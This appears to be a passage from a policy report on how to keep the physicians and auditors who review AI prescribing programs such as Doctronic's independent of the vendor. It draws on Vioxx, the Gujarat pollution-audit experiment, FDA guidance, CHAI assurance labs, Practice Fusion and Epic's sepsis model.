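A Merck employee attended all the board's meetings, including its private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Merck's lawyer said her presence did not stifle discussion. Around the time of the 2006 guidance, sponsors often tried to seat their own employees on such boards or have them sit in, according to Cytel's *The FDA's New Draft Guidance on DMCs*. But a board's main protection is that the company doesn't see how the treatment groups compare, and having an employee in the room removes it.

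Accounts differ over who decided which heart attacks to count. According to NPR, the board asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible, and Weinblatt insisted when Merck wanted to wait. Merck then proposed to count only events reported by a date one month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed. In Pharm Exec's *Thought Leader Scientific Expression*, Thomas Schnitzer, who had run trials of similar drugs, said that the board itself chose the date. Schnitzer also had a tie to Merck, because he was working for a company that had just signed a deal with it.

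The cut-off left three of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib out of the published article, which lowered the reported rate from about 0.5 to 0.4 percent. Readers could still see a large difference, but it was smaller than the one the trial had found.

None of this proves that money influenced the board. Its members' expertise may have mattered as much. A letter defending Merck, in reply to the *BMJ* article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, described the members as outside rheumatologists and gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, "a fitting line-up" for a trial about the stomach. That is a fair defence of the original choice, but nobody on that list specialised in the heart. Utah could make a similar mistake if it chose reviewers for their knowledge of blood pressure and the program's worst errors involved antidepressants.

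Regulators had already approved rofecoxib, so ending VIGOR early would not by itself have taken it off the market. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*.

### Institutional review boards

An institutional review board decides whether a study on people may begin or continue. Under federal rules, the board needs at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not vote or otherwise take part in the review. If the board refuses a study, the university or hospital cannot overrule it.

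The voting rule works well when one member of a board has a conflict, but it does nothing about a conflict that the whole board shares. Many drug companies now send their trials to commercial boards, which charge a fee for each review and may lose the client to a competitor if they are too strict. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that it had invented a surgical gel and a study to test it, then submitted the plan to three commercial boards. One of them, Coast IRB, approved it. Coast could have done so while following the voting rule, because none of its members had a stake in the gel.

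The other two boards rejected the study, so charging a fee does not in itself make a board careless. Commercial boards are often faster than university ones, and a single board can review a trial at 50 hospitals. Universities also have an interest in approving studies that bring them grants.

A board with the power to stop a study also needs someone to tell it about the danger. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from lawsuits to examine two other rofecoxib trials, in people with Alzheimer's disease or cognitive impairment. For the two trials together, Merck had told the FDA of 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on rofecoxib and 17 among 1,075 on placebo. Its method made the risk look smaller than another analysis did, which found that patients on rofecoxib died at about three times the rate of those on placebo. When the FDA raised questions in December 2001, Merck did not take them to an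 institutional review board, and it disclosed that one of the two trials had no safety board. One of the two researchers had worked for a plaintiff's attorney, so they had a conflict of interest too, but others could check much of their account against the FDA's records.

### Medical review officers

US transport law comes closest to banning the arrangement that Doctronic appears to use. Truck drivers, pilots and other workers in safety-sensitive jobs must take drug tests. When the laboratory finds an opioid in a driver's urine, the result goes to a medical review officer, a physician who asks the driver for an explanation. If the driver has a valid prescription, the officer reports the test to the employer as negative.

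The Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.101* forbids a laboratory to have any relationship with the physician who reviews its results that creates a conflict of interest "or the appearance of a conflict". Its first example is a laboratory that employs that physician. A vendor-employed physician would have the same relationship with an AI company.

The rule also bars a laboratory from recommending particular physicians, offering the employer a discount for using one, sharing premises with a physician who reviews its results, or letting one hold a financial interest in it, according to FindLaw's *What relationship may a laboratory have with an MRO?*. The ban on recommendations extends to lists of physicians the laboratory does not employ, which today's rule names as a conflict. The Department of Transportation's *49 CFR Part 40 Interpretation*, which predates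 the current wording, includes a question about whether a laboratory could supply such a list as "one-stop shopping". The physician has a matching duty towards the laboratory under *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.125*.

These rules leave the physician dependent on the employer, which still appoints and pays them. A trucking company that is short of drivers, for example, might prefer a negative result. The law deals with conflicts of interest involving the laboratory because the physician has to check the laboratory's work.

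The arrangement is practical because the customer, rather than the laboratory, can hire the physician. A hospital that bought a prescribing program could do the same. Doctronic's customers are patients, and a patient paying $4 to renew amlodipine will not hire a physician to check the renewal, so the state would have to act in their place.

### The physician who declares death

Under the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which every state has adopted in some form, the physician who determines the time of a patient's death may not take part in removing or transplanting the organs. A surgeon with a dying patient has an honourable reason to hope for a kidney, and the rule keeps that surgeon from deciding when the donor is dead.

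The hospital can still employ both physicians, and it may earn a good deal from transplants. The rule is cheap because it separates the physicians' tasks without requiring them to have different employers. It probably works best when physicians follow a fixed procedure, such as the tests for brain death, which leaves less room for an employer's preferences.

A vendor could copy this by keeping reviewers away from the team that builds and sells the program. That would reduce bias from friendship and pride in the product, but would do little to reduce bias from pay or fear of dismissal.

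Separating two physicians also does not prevent other people from applying pressure. In 2025 federal investigators examined 351 cases at an organ procurement organisation serving Kentucky in which patients or their families had authorised donation but it did not go ahead. They found that 73 of the patients had shown neurological signs incompatible with donation. The staff pressing for donation were not the physicians whom the rule separates.

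### Outside reviewers in hospitals

When colleagues question a surgeon's competence, the hospital usually asks other physicians on its staff to review the surgeon's cases. In a small hospital, the only qualified reviewers may be the surgeon's partners or rivals, so the hospital can send the charts to a specialist elsewhere. The specialist writes an opinion, and a hospital committee decides whether to restrict the surgeon's work.

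The hospital chooses and pays the specialist and selects the charts. If a surgeon has done 500 operations and the hospital sends only five that went badly, the specialist cannot tell whether the surgeon is worse than average. State laws generally keep the findings confidential to encourage physicians to be candid, so a patient may never learn about them. If a hospital restricts a surgeon's privileges for more than 30 days, it must report the restriction to a national data bank that other hospitals consult.

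In the best-known abuse of peer review, the reviewers had reason to be harsh because they competed with the physician under review. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, had declined a partnership in the town's main clinic and opened his own practice. Physicians from the clinic then took part in proceedings to end his right to work at the local hospital. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that Oregon's regulation of peer review did not shield them from his antitrust claim. Hospitals that want protection from such lawsuits under a 1986 federal law should keep a physician's direct competitors off the hearing panel.

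Physicians who are independent of the vendor can also have a financial conflict of interest when they review AI prescribing. For example, a family doctor who charges for visits to renew prescriptions loses income if a program renews them for $4.

### The Gujarat experiment

The case for all these arrangements rests mostly on reasoning and experience. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a change in who controls the reviewer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator.

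The regulator already recertified auditors every two years, limited how many plants each team could audit, barred audit firms from staying with a plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors. They typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

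The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20 percent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
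4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they had matched the engineers. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of those plants met the limit for particles from their boilers, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

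The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the change did not depend on finding better auditors. This result is more hopeful than the one from the black lung records, where most of the gap between physicians remained when the government paid for the reading.

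Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. A few very dirty control plants account for part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

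The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. When it took action against plants at over ten times the limit, it warned of closure or cut off utilities more than 70 percent of the time. For plants slightly above the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Likewise, a more accurate agreement rate would protect few patients in Utah if the state did not act when the rate fell.

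Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the gross cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, mostly from imperfect figures on pollution's harm. The experiment also lasted only two years, and they warned that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the treatment group got all four parts of the package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Random assignment might have produced most of the effect, or it might have had no effect without the repeat measurements. Testing every combination of the four parts would have meant dividing the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small would not have given reliable answers.

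The researchers had good reasons to combine central payment, random assignment, adequate fees and checks on the auditors' work. Paying auditors from a central fund achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient one. An auditor assigned at random may skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. And a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money without doing the work, or take a bribe from the plant.

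The bonus for accuracy began a year after the rest, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. The researchers took this as a sign that the bonus made auditors more accurate. But they had not randomised its timing, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

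Utah could not cite Gujarat as evidence for paying Doctronic's reviewers from a state fund while still letting the company choose them. It also should not expect an 80 percent improvement from the full set of Gujarat reforms. The audits there were so bad that they had a lot of room to improve, and nobody has shown that Doctronic's physicians approve files they have not read.

The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy, because no instrument can measure whether renewing amlodipine was appropriate the way one in a chimney can measure pollution. Planted errors are the closest substitute, since whoever writes the file knows the right answer. The state could pay reviewers a bonus for catching them, provided reviewers also lost money for rejecting sound renewals, so that they couldn't earn the bonus by simply rejecting everything.

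### Reviewers chosen by a medical board

A medical board could appoint the reviewers of an AI prescribing program. Utah's board will reportedly appoint one physician at Nolla. The board already knows which physicians have disciplinary records. The reviewers would need fixed terms, access to the original answers and medication records, the power to stop an unsafe renewal, and the right to report directly to the state.

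The company could reasonably object that the board is not neutral. Most members of Utah's board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, and physicians stand to lose work to such programs. To keep either side from picking a reviewer it favours, the board could publish a list of qualified physicians, the company could strike out a few names, and the state could draw reviewers at random from the rest.

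### A fee that the state holds

The company could pay the state, which would assign and pay the reviewers. This would be closest to the Gujarat reform, but the money there came from funds raised for the study, so the experiment did not test charging the plants.

The cost of outside review depends on how many files the reviewers read. If a reviewer costs $150 an hour and spends nine minutes on a file, about as long as physicians took on a diagnostic case, each review would cost $22.50. Having outsiders approve every renewal in advance would therefore cost more than five times Doctronic's $4 fee, and patients might run out of tablets while they waited. Having them review 100 of every 1,000 renewals afterwards would cost $2.25 per renewal, still more than half the fee, but wouldn't make any patient wait longer.

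Reviewing a fixed number of files would be more affordable than reviewing a fixed percentage. Rereading 100 files a month costs $2,250 whether the program issues 1,000 renewals or 10,000. At 10,000, that is 22.5 cents per renewal. The larger program would also get nearly the same precision from 100 files, because the margin of error depends mostly on how many files reviewers read and hardly at all on what fraction of the total they read.

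Rereading by outsiders would therefore work best if the company's own physicians also kept checking renewals before they go out. Auditors and engineers divided the work in the same way in Gujarat, where the auditors took all the readings and the engineers repeated a fifth of them.

### Academic evaluators

University researchers are more likely than a panel of practising physicians to know how to design a blinded study, write planted errors and calculate how many files they need. Their salaries often do not depend on the vendor, and they gain professionally from publishing a surprising result, including one that is bad for the vendor.

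University researchers may still depend on the vendor for data. A researcher who hopes to study the next version of the program has a reason to soften criticism of this one, and a contract that lets the vendor delay or veto publication would undo much of the benefit of independent review. Some universities also build or invest in medical AI. Grants, contracts and ethics approval can take months, and by then the company may have replaced the program under study.

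Also, few people understand prescribing, statistics and language models well enough to serve as reviewers, and some of them already advise AI companies. If Utah excluded everyone with a tie to any AI company, the remaining reviewers might know too little. It could instead exclude only people with ties to the vendor or its direct competitors and publish reviewers' other ties, or divide the work so that physicians judge the files and a statistician with no clinical role designs the sample.

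The government could also build some of this expertise itself. The NIH has run a pilot with MITRE, a non-profit that operates federally funded research centres, on assuring the quality of AI used in research, but the pilot did not test prescribing programs.

### Private assurance laboratories

A specialised laboratory could spread the cost of scarce experts over many customers. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose backers include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health, has promoted a network of private laboratories that would test medical AI. CHAI describes testing a tool before it goes into use, during its introduction and afterwards. The laboratories have no role in government regulation.

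How independent outside reviewers are depends on the contract. Under the rules in the *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook* (Hill, 2025), the customer, who may well be the tool's developer, hires the laboratory and specifies the test data. The laboratory cannot stop anyone from using the tool, and it keeps the results confidential unless the customer agrees to share them. Publication in CHAI's national registry is optional.

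If the developer is the customer, these answers seem much the same as they were in Gujarat before the reform. A company whose program does badly on frail patients could specify test data that includes few of them, or have the program tested several times and publish only the best result.

CHAI does have safeguards. Hill's handbook bans payments tied to a particular outcome, selective reporting, and undisclosed partnerships between developers and data suppliers. A laboratory must disclose its conflicts and pricing publicly, keep records that an auditor can trace, and have a policy to protect whistleblowers. CHAI can audit the laboratory. But a first violation of the conflict-of-interest policy brings a written warning. A second removes the laboratory from CHAI's list for three months, and a third removes it with a chance to return after a year.

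The policy also relies mainly on disclosing conflicts, whereas the transport rule forbids them. CHAI may have little choice, because the institutions with the most expertise and patient data also have the most ties. Its early plans placed laboratories at members such as Duke, Mayo and Stanford, according to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that Mount Sinai, a New York health system, is both a partner and an investor in the testing company BeeKeeperAI. A hospital that invests in a laboratory gains when developers hire that laboratory, and developers may prefer one known for favorable results.

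CHAI members have argued about who should pay. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*, some worried that a developer who paid would expect a stamp of approval, and one suggested that hospitals might pay more to avoid that conflict. But large hospitals can afford better testing than small ones, and if developers pay, they will probably add the cost to their prices. According to Health Podcast Network, an evaluation is expected to cost thousands of dollars, which a company could afford far more easily than a rural clinic.

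Federal officials have objected on different grounds. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services, called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. CHAI had about 3,000 members but had certified only two laboratories. A new company would have reason to worry if larger competitors helped write the test, and with so few laboratories it could not easily go elsewhere.

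Utah could avoid several of these problems by hiring the laboratory itself. Under Hill's handbook, any organisation can hire a certified laboratory, so the state could choose one without ties to Doctronic, require test data that include frail patients and people with failing kidneys, and agree in advance to publish the results. Doctronic would reimburse the state whatever the outcome. The laboratory could then run thousands of old cases through the program before the program renewed any prescriptions. Someone would still have to review real renewals afterwards, because old records cannot show how a patient will answer the program's questions.

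## How regulators and professional bodies have treated clinical decision tools

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, provided the clinician can "independently review" the basis of the advice. "Independently" here means that the clinician weighs the reasons for the advice instead of simply accepting it. The condition does not depend on who pays the clinician, although a vendor could mistake it for a rule about independent review. Software could meet it even if the vendor employed every physician using the software. It could also fail when the physicians had no tie to the vendor, if they saw only the word "renew" without the reasons for it.

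A company can therefore truthfully say that physicians independently review its recommendations, and a patient can easily mistake this for a claim about conflicts of interest.

### Four conditions for the exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It issued the current text on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of that text, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

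1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

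The main change in 2026 helps programs that give a single recommendation. Under the older guidance, exempt software could only provide a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will now refrain from regulating software that gives one recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms and past prescriptions can qualify, and in principle so can one that recommends renewing amlodipine.

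The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software needs, how it reaches a recommendation, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing, so that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. The exemption from device regulation does not cover software for urgent decisions, because clinicians have no time to check the recommendation and automation bias gets worse. The FDA distinguishes between following bad advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A reviewer who sees only an incomplete patient history is at risk of the second error.

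### Applying the conditions in Utah

No court or regulator appears to have applied these conditions to Utah's pilots. A reasonable attempt might look like this:

| Condition | Doctronic, phase one | Doctronic, later phases | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis of medical images | Probably met | Probably met | Not met |
| Works from medical information | Met | Met | Met for the medical history, but not the face scan |
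| Advises a professional | Arguable | Not met | Arguable at first, then not met |
| Professional can review the basis | Depends on the file and the time allowed | Not met before the drug is issued | Depends on the file at first, then not met |

HealthDay reported that Nolla's program scans the patient's face, rates how oily the skin is and scores the acne from clear to severe. The FDA counts dermatology pictures as medical images, so Nolla would fall outside the exemption no matter who reviewed its prescriptions. Doctronic also processes a photograph, but it reads a name off a pill bottle, which is very different from interpreting a picture of skin.

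Doctronic's case depends more on who receives the advice. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, and Doctronic's patients use the program directly. But in phase one the recommendation to renew goes to a physician, who can refuse it. Doctronic could argue that its program advises that physician and that the patient only supplies information.

If that argument succeeded, the physician's presence would help keep the program out of device regulation, a benefit to the vendor separate from catching mistakes. The vendor would get this benefit however it paid the physician and however rarely the physician disagreed with the program. The argument would be much harder to make once the program issued renewals by itself, because nobody would receive a recommendation before the patient received the drug, even if a physician read the file a month later.

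Even in phase one, the physician needs time to review the basis for a recommendation. Renewing amlodipine is not an emergency, but a quota of 40 files an hour could leave a reviewer as little time as an emergency would. The FDA's guidance covers time pressure caused by the patient's condition but doesn't seem to cover pressure from an employer.

A program that fails these conditions is a device, but selling it isn't necessarily illegal. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software, and a company can seek clearance for the rest. In December 2025 the agency cleared a product from UpDoc in which a language model performs a narrow function under a clinician's supervision.

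### What the FDA has said about Utah

The FDA has said little about the pilots, and its statements are hard to reconcile. Becker's Hospital Review reported that in January 2026 the agency declined to comment on Doctronic's program, telling Politico that the issue was outside its regulatory purview. By July, a spokesperson was saying that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. These statements leave unclear whether the program needs no FDA authorisation or the agency has let it run without one.

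Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs, so signing it did not settle the question of FDA permission.

Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is the practice of medicine, which states regulate. In a Utah Department of Commerce news release, Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the pilots, called the principle "doctor, not device". Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, disagrees, arguing in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the program meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. He also points to a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests that current law does not clearly allow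 it. This is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt. The consumer group Public Citizen quotes an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that also concluded the chatbot "should probably be considered a device".

The FDA could change its position even if the program stays the same. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later decide that Doctronic needs authorisation. For now, Utah's officials have to judge the evidence from Doctronic's physicians without a federal review of the program to compare it with.

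### A federal proposal for independent graders

The FDA considered independence from the vendor in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, published on 18 August 2026. The FDA says the paper's approach to assessment was inspired by how physicians train and qualify.

The FDA would rate each function on two scales, how strongly the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could cause (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). In the FDA's examples, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). A program that renewed amlodipine by itself would be at the autonomous end of the action scale, and requiring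 a physician's approval would presumably lower it to supervised action. Tools for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

According to Innolitics, the FDA suggests that the experts who grade a program's test results should be independent of both the company seeking approval and the developer of the underlying model. The same would apply to a language model used as a grader. Under such a rule, Doctronic could not have reviewed its own 500 urgent-care visits or used a language model it ran to review them. Once a device is in use, independent clinicians might review a sample of its real cases.

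The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls the agency's willingness to consider this exchange a notable theme of the FDA's paper. Innolitics supports the exchange, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company. The firm sells its services to such companies, but its argument about versions is a good one. However, monitoring would then have to supply much of the evidence that a trial would otherwise have provided. If the vendor employed the people doing the monitoring, the FDA could not check that evidence as it could check a trial's.

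The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* binds no one and describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance. Patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed on 19 October, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA wants the responses to inform future guidance, which could take a long time. Covington points out that the key guidance documents came only years after a similar 2019 paper on AI devices.

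Groups representing providers asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developers probably do know the most about their tools, but a company can be liable for a product's failures without also judging its test results. The argument for holding the company liable is much stronger than the argument for letting it evaluate its own product.

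### Practice Fusion's pain alert

Physicians with no ties to a software company can still act on advice in its software that a third party paid for. Practice Fusion gave medical practices free electronic health records and earned much of its income from advertising and drug companies. In 2016 it accepted nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to add an alert about pain to its software. Prosecutors did not name the company, but news reports identified it as Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin.

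The alert prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain level, then assess the pain in more detail, then draw up a treatment plan. The listed treatments included extended-release opioids, which the sponsor sold. The sponsor's marketing staff helped design the alert. It ran until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. According to prosecutors, doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. Doctors were not randomly assigned to receive it, so the alert may not explain the whole difference.

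The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly pay or accept money for recommending a product that a federal health program will pay for. Drug companies typically pay doctors in these cases, but here the money went to the company that wrote the doctor's software, and prosecutors treated the alert as the paid recommendation. They did not have to prove that any particular prescription was wrong.

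Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million. About $26 million was for criminal fines and forfeiture. The rest settled civil claims, which also covered alerts for other drug companies and false statements about what the software could do. Prosecutors deferred two criminal charges on several conditions, including that an independent oversight organisation approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion used it.

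That condition placed the independent check at the source of the problem. The doctors who saw the alert worked for their own practices, could ignore it and had licences to lose, so hiring more independent doctors would not have fixed the problem. Similarly, an outside physician who reviewed Doctronic's renewals against the program's own rules would pass on any bias in those rules. No one has accused Doctronic of taking money from a drug company, and its patients pay for their own renewals. But the company has suggested that insurers might one day cover the cost. If they did, someone with no stake in the outcome would need to examine how the program chooses which drugs to renew.

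### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, also sells a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It calculates a risk score every few minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before researchers outside the company published a large test of its accuracy.

In its own documents, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported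 an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital.

At the threshold examined in the study, the model would have sent alerts for 18 percent of all patients and still missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had the condition. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases, whom the hospital's clinicians had failed to give timely antibiotics. Alerts arguably matter most for these patients.

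Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital. A different threshold could have reduced the false alarms or caught more cases, but not both. It would not have changed the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Timing and different definitions of sepsis may each explain part of the gap between the company's figure and Michigan's.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), by Fahad Kamran and other Michigan researchers, examined how the sepsis model's accuracy depended on the timing of its scores. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 percent of the time. This fell to 62 percent using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent using only scores from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's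 apparent accuracy may therefore have come from clinicians, whose orders fed into the score. The opposite problem arises when a Doctronic reviewer sees the recommendation first, because the program then influences the physician. In both cases, the two judgements agree partly because one depends on the other.

A weak predictor can still be useful if staff respond to it well. In a randomised trial of about 600 patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed the model's alerts to emergency doctors and pharmacists for half of the patients. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, versus 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial covered only one hospital, and the pharmacists' involvement may have mattered as much as the score.

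Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. According to the health news outlet STAT, Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on clinicians' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address some of the criticism, but training on local patients means that each hospital may be running a somewhat different model. A hospital therefore can't learn from Michigan's results or Epic's how well its own copy works.

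The Michigan team could test the model without relying on Epic to choose the cases or judge the outcomes, because their hospital was Epic's customer and held the patients' records. Customers can have conflicts of interest too. STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had given some hospitals financial incentives to adopt its algorithms. But Doctronic serves patients directly rather than through a hospital, so an outsider who wanted to repeat the Michigan study in Utah would have to get the records from Doctronic.

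### Disclosure rules for health records

Federal rules require some of the information that would have helped doctors using either product. The Department of Health and Human Services certifies electronic health records, and practices need certified records to earn full payment from some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required developers of certified records to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include who developed and funded the tool, what it is intended for, which patients its training data covered, whether anyone tested it on outside data, and who carried out that test.

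The last of these items is unusual because it lets a hospital see whether a reported accuracy figure came from the vendor or from somebody else. The rule does not require outside testing, and a developer that has none can report that the information is unavailable. The rule also does not apply to companies like Doctronic unless a certified record supplies their tools.

The Practice Fusion case shows that disclosure by itself can achieve little. Certification standards at the time already required that users be able to see who had funded a decision support alert, yet the company's pain alert ran for almost three years. A doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to open a separate screen to find out who paid for an alert.

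In December 2025 the department proposed removing the 2024 rule's disclosure requirements for AI tools. The proposal was part of a package known as HTI-5 and of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers. The 2024 rule remains in effect unless a final rule replaces it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

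The AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority and support goes further than the American exemption, which requires only that a professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation. A reviewer with 96 seconds per file might have grounds to complain of too little support. But the Act does not require the overseer to be independent of the developer. If Doctronic operated in Europe, it would be both developer and user and could appoint its own physicians as overseers.

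Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The body may not design, sell or advise on the devices it assesses, and its assessors' pay may not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results. It examines the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale, audits the company at least once a year, and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

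The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, much as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals, which makes it harder to look for a lenient one. Assessments can still fail. The German body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A notified body also assesses the product and the company, so it would not routinely review a sample of amlodipine renewals each month.

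The two laws apply on different dates:

- The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, although some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply.
- The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses that it lists by name, such as emergency triage and pricing health insurance, apply from 2 December 2027.
- Its duties for AI in products that already need outside assessment, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

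An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed both AI Act dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirement for a competent overseer may never apply in its present form to medical devices, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the devices to a part of the Act under which the high-risk requirements would not apply directly.

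### What professional bodies ask about independence

Physicians' organisations have published a good deal about AI, but much less about who should employ the physician who checks it. The American Medical Association (AMA) comes closest in Opinion 10.1.1 of its *Code of Medical Ethics*, which covers physicians who work as medical directors for insurers and other third parties but does not address software. Under the opinion, these physicians should help write fair guidelines, apply them evenly to all patients, and put patients' interests above any personal interest, financial or otherwise, that the job creates.

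The opinion applies well to a vendor's reviewer. A physician who, to please Doctronic, counts a doubtful renewal as an agreement would plainly breach it. But the opinion accepts that the vendor employs the physician, and it relies on the physician's conscience. The forensic experts who scored offenders' files showed that people often fail to notice their own bias. The AMA also cannot make Doctronic follow the opinion.

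Under the AMA's policy on AI, qualified people should intervene at specified points in decisions that AI influences, and earlier when the potential for harm is greater. The policy does not appear to address whether those people are independent of the developer. Under the same policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for the system's failures. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its program, but Stanford Law School reported that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for the program.

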